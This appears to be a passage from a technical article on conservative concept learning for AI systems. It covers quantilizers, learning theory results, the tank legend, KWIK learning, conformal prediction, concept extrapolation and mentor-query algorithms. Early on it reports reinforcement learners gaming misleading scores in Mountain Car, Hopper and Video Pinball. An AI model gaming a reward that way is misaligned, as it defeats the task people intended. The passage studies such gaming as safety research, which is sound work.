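The same inequality also limits the quantilizer's probability of solving a task to at most *s*/*q*, where *s* is the probability that the trusted source solves it. The table gives both limits for a base cost of 0.001 and a source that succeeds once in a hundred tries.

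| *q* | Highest possible expected cost | Highest possible chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% |

Making *q* smaller than *s* adds risk without making success more reliable. If the trusted distribution solves a problem only once in a million tries, *q* must be about one in a million for reliable success, and the limit on expected cost rises to a million times the base cost. To keep that limit at 0.001, the base cost must be one in a billion. The trusted distribution therefore has to produce good solutions often enough to find and be very safe relative to how often it succeeds. Taylor and colleagues call choosing such a distribution the main problem with quantilizers.

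A quantilizer can draw on people's knowledge of what matters through its trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that could lower cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this if the trusted distribution makes it very improbable, as a distribution based on doctors' behaviour would. But if the distribution were a very accurate prediction of one particular doctor, it might put nearly all its weight on what that doctor was about to do anyway, leaving the quantilizer little to choose from.

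Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If a system quantilizes two decisions separately with *q* = 0.01, the limit on expected harm for the pair is 1/*q*<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, times the pair's expected harm under the base distribution. The system might buy one chemical today and another tomorrow, each an ordinary purchase, although hardly anyone would buy both. Treating the two purchases as a single plan brings the factor back down to 100, but the system must then plan everything at the start. Quantilizers can also do badly when ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly. The expected harm of ordinary actions is then high but balanced by an equally high benefit, and the quantilizer may multiply the harm without keeping the benefit.

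*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers scores that leave out benefits as well as harms. Suppose an action's hidden benefit can be as large as *b*, and the demonstrators do no hidden harm on average. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may still fall up to 99*b* short of its score, because the best one per cent of actions can include the hidden harms and leave out the benefits that balanced them. If hidden benefits have no limit, the guarantee disappears, and imitation is the only safe choice. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either plain imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. Methods that maximise a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the demonstrations can have no guarantee, since they may choose something that no demonstrator did.

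Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with misleading scores. In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley, the score rewarded being far to the right. A reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot should move forward, the score rewarded leaning forward, and the learner leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, a learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat these learners in all three environments, but a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, with *q* = 0.01. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments, including Video Pinball, the only one in which the guarantee applied. Carey had 380 demonstrations for that game, so the best one per cent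 was about four games, which is very little to train on. According to LessWrong's *Quantilization*, the idea is more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Producing without identifying

A quantilizer relies on a trusted source of actions. A result in learning theory suggests that a system might sometimes do without one and generate valid new instances from examples alone, even if it never identifies the concept the examples came from.

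The setting goes back to E Mark Gold in 1967. An adversary picks a set from an infinite list that the learner knows, then reveals only members of the set, one at a time and in any order, so that every member eventually appears. Gold proved that, in general, the learner cannot be guaranteed to eventually name the right set and stick to it. Suppose the candidates are arithmetic progressions of integers, some with a starting point and some that run on in both directions. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 up", then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. If the learner keeps changing its guess, the set is all the integers, and the learner never settles on it. If the learner stops changing its guess, the adversary stops going down, and the learner's final guess is wrong.

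In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied an easier task, in which the learner only has to produce members it has not yet seen, and must always succeed after some point. In the progressions example, two numbers are enough. Every progression that contains 3 and 10 also contains 17, 24 and 31, so a learner that has seen 3 and 10 can produce any of these without error. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the set of items shared by all remaining candidates the closure. Taylor and colleagues had proposed defining a conservative concept in the same way, as the unambiguous positives.

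The closure can be too small. If the candidates also include progressions with any finite collection of stray numbers added, every number seen so far might be a stray, so the closure shrinks to the examples themselves and we are back to the memorising learner. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by letting the learner guess. It takes the two largest numbers seen so far and continues upwards by the difference between them. Its early guesses may be wrong, but once all the strays have appeared and the two largest numbers belong to the progression, every guess is right.

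Their general method works for any countable list of infinite sets. At step *t*, the learner looks at the first *t* candidates and discards those that the examples contradict. It goes down the remaining list and keeps a candidate only if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it, so the kept sets are nested. It then produces a new instance from the last and smallest of them. The true set is somewhere on the list, and the examples eventually contradict every earlier candidate that does not contain all of it. After that, the learner always keeps the true set, and everything it keeps further down lies inside the true set. The instances it produces therefore belong to the true set, even though the learner never finds out which of the nested sets that is.

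The learner's output can lose variety, because the sets it draws from may keep shrinking. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for most collections of candidates, a large class of generators, including models that predict text one token at a time, cannot both avoid invalid output and cover the whole set. Covering the whole set in the strongest sense is as hard as identifying it, a result that *Representative Language Generation* (2025) also reports. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a range of tasks between the two extremes, graded by how much of the set the learner must cover. Kalavasis and colleagues also found that counterexamples remove the conflict between validity and coverage for any countable collection.

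These papers are about generating language and do not discuss conservative concepts, so applying them to burritos is an extrapolation, though *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) mentions later work that extended the theorem beyond language. A task AI could accept the loss of variety, since someone who wants one safe burrito does not need every kind. The method also supports the preference for narrow concepts. Positive examples can never contradict a candidate that is too broad, so a learner that takes the first candidate that fits may keep it forever. Moving towards smaller sets avoids getting stuck this way.

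The guarantee is much weaker than a burrito maker needs. It allows any finite number of mistakes, and someone may eat a poisoned burrito before they stop. The learner gets no feedback and cannot tell when it has made its last mistake. If the list of candidates is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan can state in advance how many examples are enough, and the learner can wait until it has seen them. For infinite lists, *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports Charikar and Pabbaraju's proof that a learner that can only check whether an item belongs to a candidate set is not always guaranteed a number of examples that is enough regardless of their order. In both cases, the true concept must be on the list and the learner must receive the examples exactly as they are, but a camera shows only one side of a burrito.

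The theorem's learner also doesn't rank the members of its current set, and picks the first unseen item in a fixed order. A task AI usually looks for the best item by some measure, such as the cheapest burrito or the one with the highest score. While the set still wrongly includes some items, the theorem's learner may or may not pick one of them, but a system that searches for the cheapest item will pick one whenever it is the cheapest in the set.

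## Detecting that the examples fit more than one concept

When several candidates still fit its examples, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner moves to the smallest one without reporting that the others fit. In conservative concept learning, the system should notice the competing candidates and let a person choose between them. Taylor and colleagues introduce this problem, inductive ambiguity identification, with a story about tanks.

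### The tank story

In one version of the story, the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well with so little data that the researchers became suspicious. They found that every picture of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every picture of an American tank from a cloudy one, so the network only had to measure brightness.

The tank story is probably untrue. Taylor and colleagues cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a legend and told a different version, which compares pictures of tanks half hidden in a wood with pictures of the same wood without them. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the many later versions disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and what the network learned instead of tanks, which may be clouds, shadows or the way someone developed the film. None can be traced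 to a report of the project, and *Detecting Tanks* points out that nobody has come forward as having worked on it.

The story may have started with a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised at a talk in Los Angeles. In an email reproduced in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he wrote that the talk, about half a century earlier, was on a network that could detect tanks, and that he suggested it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had checked. The talk may have concerned the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who recognised tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Kanal recalled that their method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their group's 1962 report describes a processing step that removes differences in overall brightness, which would have made the mistake Fredkin suggested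 unlikely.

Better-attested cases are less dramatic. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, told Taylor and colleagues that his laboratory had once made microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which the accuracy of a car classifier fell from 57 to 36 per cent when they moved it from one collection of images to another. This loss is serious but short of a collapse, which supports the essay's view that the tank story exaggerates the danger for ordinary image classifiers. The story still illustrates the danger for a system that searches for things to make, because a search can concentrate on cases where brightness no longer indicates whether a tank is present.

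### A different idea or a finer boundary

Computer scientists have long studied learners that ask questions, but such a learner could still learn the wrong concept in the tank parable. Suppose it has concluded that bright pictures are the ones with tanks and must now find the minimum brightness. Each question halves the range, so seven are enough to find the threshold to within one unit on a scale from 0 to 100. Yudkowsky imagined a learner that does this by showing its user random pixels at intermediate levels of brightness. The user doesn't know what the learner is testing and truthfully labels them all "not tanks". The learner concludes that a picture must be very bright to contain a tank, so it has a more precise threshold for the wrong concept.

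A person looking at the same photographs would notice that someone might be pointing at tanks, the weather or brightness. They would ask which one was meant, or produce a new picture that separates the possibilities. Yudkowsky thinks the system should do the same and notice when more than one plausible concept describes the boundary, instead of assuming its basic concept is right and working out the details.

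Active learning comes close to doing this if its hypotheses are varied enough. An active learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data well and has a person label images that will rule some of them out. In the tank case, it could look for an American tank in sunshine, which would separate tank type from brightness. In 2016, Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues studied a variant in which the learner can also request a counterexample to a hypothesis, and found that this sometimes speeds up learning exponentially. Taylor and colleagues point out that people would need to understand the hypotheses. Someone could refute "bright means Soviet" with one photograph, but few people could find a counterexample to a hypothesis expressed as the weights of a neural network.

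Most guarantees for active learning also assume that the system will meet the same kind of data in use as in training. But the system's own behaviour could change that data. For example, the Soviets might disguise their tanks once they learned that the system existed, much as spammers reword their messages to get past a filter.

### Knows What It Knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learning problem, usually called KWIK learning, without that assumption. An adversary picks the correct rule from a hypothesis class *H* given to the learner, then presents inputs one at a time in any order. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", written ⊥. If a prediction is off by more than a tolerance ε, the learner fails the whole run, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. After each ⊥, the learner observes the correct output,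 perhaps with noise. It must also keep the number of ⊥s below a fixed limit, whatever the adversary does.

The simplest algorithm for a finite class works as follows, provided that the rules are deterministic and the labels contain no errors:

1. Start with every rule in *H*.
2. When an input arrives, work out the label that each remaining rule gives it.
3. If the labels are all the same, answer with that label.
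4. If they differ, answer ⊥, receive the correct label and discard every rule that gave a different one.

The correct rule is in *H* and always matches the label the person gives, so the learner never discards it. When all the remaining rules give the same label, that label is therefore correct. The learner asks the person only when the remaining rules give different labels, so each question removes at least one rule. Since the correct rule always remains, the learner asks at most |*H*| − 1 questions.

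Li and colleagues illustrate the gain with a bar where one regular, the instigator, always starts a fight unless another, the peacemaker, is there. The learner has to predict from who is present whether a fight will break out. With 20 regulars, there are more than a million possible groups, and a learner that memorised the outcomes might have to ask about all of them. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner that rules out pairs needs to ask at most 379 questions.

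The check can also be manageable when the class of concepts is infinite. Suppose the cost of travelling along a road is the sum of three features, each multiplied by an unknown weight. The learner has seen that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A road with (0, 1, 1) must then cost 2, because its features are the first road's minus the second's. The examples don't determine the cost of a road with (0, 0, 1), so the learner asks. With *d* features and no noise, it never needs more than *d* questions. Ordinary regression might instead give each feature a weight of 1, which fits both observations, and confidently predict a cost of 1 for the (0, 0, 1) road. In Li and colleagues' example, the correct cost is 0.

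### Two questions about tanks

Suppose a system has to answer yes to Soviet tanks and no to American ones. It has seen Soviet tanks only in sunshine and American tanks only under cloud. All four rules in its hypothesis class fit these examples.

| Rule for answering yes | Soviet, sun | US, cloud | US, sun | Soviet, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sunny | yes | no | yes | no |
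| Both Soviet and sunny | yes | no | no | no |
| Either Soviet or sunny | yes | no | yes | yes |

When an American tank in sunshine arrives, the rules give different answers, so the learner asks. The person answers no, which rules out "sunny" and "either". When a Soviet tank under cloud arrives next, "Soviet" and "both" give different answers, so the learner asks again. The person answers yes, which leaves only "Soviet". The learner needs two questions, one fewer than the limit of three, and would also need two if the tanks arrived in the opposite order.

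The four rules cover every way of labelling the two new kinds of case, so the answer for one doesn't help predict the answer for the other. A learner can ask fewer questions only if its hypothesis class leaves some possibilities out, and it may leave out the correct one. Suppose the class omits "Soviet". The learner still asks about the American tank in sunshine, and the answer no leaves only "both". It then answers no for the Soviet tank under cloud without asking. If the tanks arrive in the opposite order, the answer yes leaves only "either", and the learner labels the American tank in sunshine as Soviet without asking.

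The algorithm's one built-in warning comes when the learner has discarded every rule, which means the correct rule was not in the class. In a yes-or-no problem this cannot happen after the first examples, because the learner receives a label only when some of the remaining rules give yes and others no, so at least one rule survives either answer. The learner would get the warning only if someone also checked some of its confident answers. In the tank case, checking the answer about the Soviet tank under cloud would be enough, because the correct label would eliminate "both" and leave no rules.

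### What the guarantee costs

KWIK learning requires *realizability*, the assumption that the correct rule is in the hypothesis class. In a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor said that the actual universe would not be in the class, because "your hypotheses need to fit in your head". When the correct rule is missing, Li and colleagues still require the limit on questions to hold, but they no longer require accurate answers. The learner may therefore stop asking within the limit and go on giving wrong answers.

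Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the assumption that the class contains a correct rule, letting the learner's best rule differ from the truth by a limited amount. They found that learning could be substantially slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels a person must provide can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the rules are linear. If the number doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would require about a billion labels, compared with 30 in the noise-free case with a correct rule in the class.

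Some concept classes take many questions to learn even if they contain the correct rule. Suppose a safe burrito has to meet some unknown subset of 20 conditions, such as fresh meat and no traces of cleaning fluid, and the correct rule requires all 20. The learner sees burritos that each meet exactly ten conditions and asks whether each is safe. The answer is always no, but each answer rules out only the subsets that the burrito satisfied. A rule requiring a different ten conditions remains possible until the learner asks about a burrito that meets those ten. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten conditions out of 20, and the learner may have to ask about every one.

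As Li and colleagues note, a learner that is allowed to make mistakes would make at most 21 on this class. It starts with the strictest rule, rejects any burrito it is unsure about, and drops the unmet conditions each time someone tells it that a burrito it rejected was fine. Its rule is always at least as strict as the correct one, so it never accepts an unsafe burrito. This conservative concept avoids the enormous number of questions, but it rejects some good burritos, and someone has to report those rejections for the concept to widen.

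Mistakes in the other direction could also save questions. Take a class of 10,000 rules, for which the basic algorithm may need 9,999 questions. Suppose the learner asks only when at least 100 rules support each answer, and otherwise gives the majority answer. Each question then removes at least 100 rules, so the learner asks at most 99 of these questions. If a majority answer is wrong and someone tells the learner, fewer than 100 rules remain, and it can find the right one with at most 98 more questions. Allowing one mistake thus reduces the limit from 9,999 questions to 197, which is well worth it for a spam filter but far too dangerous for a system that might poison someone.

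People also mislabel things, and the basic algorithm would discard the correct rule after one wrong answer. To allow for noise, the learner has to ask about similar cases repeatedly. According to Li and colleagues, ln(2/δ)/(2ε<sup>2</sup>) observations are enough to estimate the probability of a yes to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 observations for a single input. For linear rules, noise raises their limit from *d* questions to roughly *d*<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>4</sup>.

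### A grain of truth

Taylor's talk described a Bayesian alternative, which starts from a probability for each rule. The system has a prior *Q* over the rules *f*, but the correct prior is some other distribution *P*, which nobody knows. The system should do nearly as well as if it knew *P*. This would be hopeless if *Q* could be wrong in any way at all, so Taylor assumed that, for every rule,

*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k*.

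This is a *grain of truth* assumption. *Q* must give every rule at least 1/*k* of the probability that *P* gives it, so *Q* is a mixture of *P*, with weight 1/*k*, and some other distribution. Multiplying these probabilities by any non-negative harm and summing over the rules, as in the proof for quantilizers, shows that the expected harm under *P* is at most *k* times the expected harm under *Q*. If *k* is 1,000 and the designers will accept a 1 per cent risk, the system must keep the risk under *Q* to at most 0.001 per cent.

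This would limit the number of questions. For example, if one deterministic rule is certainly correct, *Q* gives it a probability of at least 1/*k*. A learner could ask whenever the less popular answer has at least 1/*k* of the remaining probability. The correct rule never contradicts a label, so its share of the remaining probability never falls below 1/*k*. When the learner doesn't ask, the less popular answer has a smaller share than that, so the correct rule must support the more popular answer. The learner therefore never gives a wrong answer. Each question removes at least 1/*k* of the remaining probability, so the learner asks at most *k* ln *k* questions, or about 6,900 when *k* is 1,000. Unlike |*H*| − 1, this limit is finite even when the list of rules is infinite.

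Designers still have to choose *k*. If they make it too small, the learner can ignore the correct rule as a negligible minority. In the tank example, removing "Soviet" gives it a probability of zero, so no value of *k* is large enough. Including the correct rule may be hardest when the rule is a person's judgement. The forum post *attacking the grain of truth problem using bayes savage* notes that a system inferring what someone wants from their behaviour presumably lacks the computing power to emulate a person precisely. The system's prior may then contain no exact model of the person whose answers it has to predict.

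Taylor's results, which she described as incomplete, suggested that a system could do fairly well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings, such as learning from a stream of labelled cases. Taylor and colleagues also considered a system that has no explicit list of rules, only a joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. Such a system would be uncertain about answers without having to be uncertain about which rule is correct. They thought a grain of truth in the joint distribution might be enough for useful guarantees, though reasoning with the full distribution would be intractable.

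### Doubt without a list of rules

Conformal prediction can be added to almost any classifier to give a set of plausible labels for each input instead of a single label. Suppose the system has 99 labelled photographs that it did not train on, and a score for how odd each one looks given its label. When a new photograph arrives, the system scores it under each possible label and keeps every label whose score is not among the five highest when combined with the other 99. If the new photograph is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that every order of the hundred is equally likely, the correct label has at most a 5 per cent chance of being left out. An ambiguous photograph tends to get more than one label, in which case the system can ask for clarification.

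Taylor and colleagues object that exchangeability is hardly weaker than the usual assumption that all the data come from one source, and that being right 95 per cent of the time is not enough where one error could be very harmful. In the tank case, the method can fail without any sign of doubt. Suppose the score measures how far a photograph's brightness is from what is usual for its label. A photograph of an American tank in sunshine then scores as ordinary for "Soviet" and very unusual for "American", so the set contains only "Soviet". This does not contradict the guarantee, because none of the 99 photographs showed an American tank in sunshine.

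In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai and colleagues dropped the assumption about test inputs and let an adversary choose them. Their learner receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs along with its labelled examples. It trains a classifier, then searches the hypothesis class for another rule that agrees with the classifier on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It abstains on those inputs and repeats the search until it finds no such rule. The rate of wrong answers on the test inputs and the rate of abstention on ordinary ones both shrink roughly as √(*d*/*n*). Here *n* is the number of training examples and also the number of test examples, and *d* is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs its rules can label in every possible way. With a class that includes "Soviet" and a batch that contains many American tanks in sunshine, the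 learner should abstain on most of those tanks. It may abstain on every input if all of them are unfamiliar. The main result still assumes that the correct rule is in the class.

Surbhi Goel, Steve Hanneke and colleagues adapted this idea in 2023 to inputs that arrive one at a time, some ordinary and some planted by an adversary. Their learner can abstain on the planted ones without penalty. It makes few errors if it knows the distribution of the ordinary inputs. They could remove this condition only for the simplest classes.

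Neural networks have no convenient list of rules to search, but designers can train several networks to make different predictions. Training the same network from several random starting points isn't enough, since the copies may all learn brightness and make the same mistakes. In 2022, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed a method that trains several classifiers to fit the same labelled examples while making their predictions on unlabelled data as independent as possible. A person then labels a few informative inputs to choose between them. With enough unlabelled pictures of American tanks in sunshine, one classifier might learn the weather and another the type of tank. No theorem guarantees that one of them will learn the intended concept, and the designers have to choose how many classifiers to train.

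### Extending the concept

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the company Aligned AI, thinks a system should be able to extend its concepts to new situations instead of stopping whenever they become unclear. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the system's model of the world changes and the features that define a goal no longer go together. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the goal across that change. A car in a new colour is an easy case, and a change in the basic laws of physics is a hard one.

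Armstrong's group published a benchmark with pictures of faces. In the training data, every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". The system then gets pictures in which the word and the expression don't match. It should detect that the two features no longer go together and generate several possible meanings for its reward.

Armstrong says that it is a human judgement that there are two candidates here. In his example, the images show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other details. The unlabelled data determine which distinctions are useful. If they contain many images of a zero above a one, it is useful to distinguish the top digit from the bottom digit. If they contain images in which only the left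 half of a digit has changed, it is useful to distinguish other features. The system can therefore find candidates without a complete list of rules from its designers, but it won't detect an ambiguity that never shows up in its data or its model of the world.

Armstrong's clearest cases of a concept with only one reasonable extension come from physics, where the old concept was often an approximation to a newer one. Physicists could carry energy over from Newton's mechanics to relativity because the two concepts are continuous. Temperature, however, has at least two descendants, a quantity defined in terms of energy and entropy, and the sensation of heat or cold. Human rights were fairly easy to extend, he argues, because there is a clear division between humans and everything else. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, it would be much less clear who had those rights.

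Armstrong thinks human values are not approximations to one underlying formula, so nothing guarantees that they have a single extension. He still hopes that the right one is easy to find. Suppose designers train a system on videos of happy people. "Make more videos like these" fits the data best, but a system with a good model of the world could also fairly simply conclude that the videos show actual people who are sometimes happy. That idea is far simpler than any connection with stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong therefore expects that a system that could rule out making videos as the goal would next find something close to the intended one, though he says he has not proved this. The heroin example suggests one reason for doubt, because "people who look happy, for whatever reason" might be simpler than the intended goal.

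If several extensions remain, the system can combine them conservatively. Armstrong's example is to add the logarithms of the different goals, which gives each one diminishing returns. A system dividing 100 units of resources between videos and happy people would then put 50 into each, whereas maximising the plain total could lead it to put everything into whichever goal yielded more per unit. Half the resources still go to videos that nobody wanted, but the other half go to happy people.

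Filan pointed out that this fails when two extensions are opposites. The evidence about someone who wants a high bank balance also fits a person who will want a low one as soon as the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point, the two goals leave no room for compromise. If they are scored as log *x* and log(1/*x*), the scores add up to zero for every balance *x*, so the system has no preference. Armstrong replied that a real change of that kind should leave traces in a person's behaviour, and that without such evidence the system should ignore sudden reversals. Filan had also asked how a system would know that the length of the blockchain is irrelevant while a change that turned off everyone's consciousness is not. Armstrong acknowledged that people use their own judgement to tell the two apart, and described conservative combination as a placeholder for a method.

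## Asking a person when the case is unclear

A system that cannot tell which of several concepts its user meant can ask. This keeps the system safe only if it recognises when it needs to ask and the person gives good answers. Learning theorists study this problem with models in which a learner can query a *mentor*, which is either a person or a fixed policy.

### A chance of catastrophe at every step

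Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider a learner that takes *T* steps in a row. At step *t* it sees an input *x<sub>t</sub>*, then either takes an action *y<sub>t</sub>* itself or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do and whose action then counts. The payoff μ<sub>t</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *y<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. The chance of getting through all the steps is therefore the product of the payoffs. If π(*x*) is the mentor's action for input *x*, the learner's regret is

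*R<sub>T</sub>* = ∏ μ<sub>t</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*, π(*x<sub>t</sub>*)) − ∏ μ<sub>t</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *y<sub>t</sub>*),

which is how much less likely it is than the mentor to avoid catastrophe. As *T* grows, the regret should go to zero, and so should the share of steps on which the learner asks.

This goal is stricter than that of most learning theory, which only requires the average loss per step to go to zero. A learner that adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure at each of 10,000 steps has a tiny average loss, but it completes all the steps without a failure only about once in 22,000 attempts.

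The learner never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns about danger only from the mentor's answers, so designers don't have to define a catastrophe, which reduces the knowledge about values they must write down.

In return, the model needs an assumption about similarity, which Plaut and his co-authors call *local generalization*. The mentor's action for one input must be almost as safe for a similar input:

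|μ<sub>t</sub>(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ<sub>t</sub>(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · (distance between *x* and *x*′).

If *L* is 1 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, applying the advice for one to the other adds at most one percentage point of risk. Without some assumption like this, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, so the learner would have to make no mistakes.

### Why occasional questions can fail

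Even with local generalization, the problem can't be solved in general. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen by a coin toss, carries no risk. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which is as steep as local generalization allows when *L* is 1. The mentor knows which action is safe in every section.

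A learner that sees a million inputs and asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the others it has to guess, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 inputs. Each wrong guess adds an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e<sup>−11</sup>, or less than one in 50,000, whereas the mentor is certain to avoid it.

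Plaut and colleagues prove that this can happen to any learner if the share of steps on which it asks a question falls toward zero as the run gets longer. In a long enough run, one can choose a number of sections much larger than the number of questions and much smaller than the number of steps, and the worst-case regret then approaches 1. Knowing *L* and the whole sequence of inputs in advance does not help the learner.

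### How the learner decides to ask

The learner fails on the sections because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity. The class can have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the class contains the correct rule. Alternatively, it can have a finite VC dimension, provided there is a limit on how tightly an adversary can concentrate the inputs in one place. Under either condition, regret and the share of queries go to zero.

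The algorithm for two actions works like this:

1. The learner keeps a finite list of policies that approximates the class, with a weight on each, and draws one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor whatever the input is, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise it looks at the action the drawn policy proposes and finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If the distance is above a threshold, the learner asks and stores the answer. If not, it takes the action.

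The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the threshold limits how much risk each one can add. With inputs that vary in one dimension, a million steps and an *L* of 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds allow about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.01 per cent of risk, so the total added risk is about 1 per cent. The learner asks the mentor on about a tenth of the steps. Unlike a KWIK learner, it may make mistakes, but only on inputs close to one where the mentor took the same action.

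The bounds are much weaker when inputs have more dimensions. With *n* dimensions, the bound on regret shrinks as *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+1)</sup> and the bound on the share of queries as *T*<sup>−1/(4*n*+2)</sup>. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the bounds are about 0.52 and 72 per cent, again without constants. These are worst-case figures, and *Ask to Learn* (2026) aims for query budgets that depend on how hard the problem is.

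### A world without resets

The 2024 model scores only survival, and it compares learner and mentor on the same inputs. A task AI also has a job to do, and its actions determine the inputs it sees next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a learner that must earn reward in a world with infinitely many states, where some actions can't be undone and the learner is never reset to the start.

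Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to a state with high reward forever, called Heaven, and the other to a state with low reward forever, called Hell. No learner can tell in advance which is which, so every guarantee has to assume something more. Many earlier guarantees assume that all errors are recoverable, or measure regret only from the states the learner has already reached. By the second measure, a learner in Hell does perfectly because no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the learner in the same state, let each act separately, and compare their total rewards.

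The proof treats reaching a state the mentor would not have reached as a kind of catastrophe. Suppose local generalization also holds for transitions, so that the mentor's advice for a similar state leads to nearly the same range of next states. A learner that follows such advice then has only a small total chance δ of leaving the mentor's path. If it leaves, it loses at most about one unit of reward at each remaining step, so its expected loss over *T* steps is at most around *T*δ. The average loss per step is therefore at most around δ, which goes to zero as *T* grows.

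The resulting bounds on total loss and total queries both grow as *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>, which Plaut and colleagues describe as only barely sublinear. With ten dimensions (*n* = 10), the bound on the share of queries falls to one in ten only after about 10<sup>22</sup> steps. At one decision a second, that is more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. The learner has to ask questions across the whole space, and Plaut and colleagues think that a set of examples collected beforehand would considerably reduce the number of questions.

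The similarity assumption may be the harder one to meet. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure of distance would have to place the two far apart. The learner needs only the distance from the present state to the nearest relevant one it has asked about, not the full encoding behind that measure. But it needs that distance exactly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The burrito problem has the same requirement, since the distance would have to give great weight to a trace of botulinum toxin. The mentor could have told the learner that poison matters, but the learner already needs some of that knowledge to realise that it should ask.

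### Delegation and pessimism

Two earlier models use a list of possible worlds instead of measuring distance. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the learner a finite number of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the learner's advisor behaves. A *trap* is a state that permanently reduces what the learner can achieve. The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and it takes a long-term optimal action with at least some small probability.

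Kosoy's learner samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every hypothesis still in play. If so, the learner takes the action, which is safe whichever hypothesis is true because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the advisor. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable. For a planning horizon of 10,000 steps, the bounds on lost reward and on the number of delegations are 1,000 and 10, each multiplied by a constant that grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. The learner can end up performing much better than its advisor, because the advisor only needs to act optimally once in a while.

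*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers an infinite list of world-models. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward across those models is highest. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would expect to get. It defers if the mentor's expected reward beats its own worst-case value by a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

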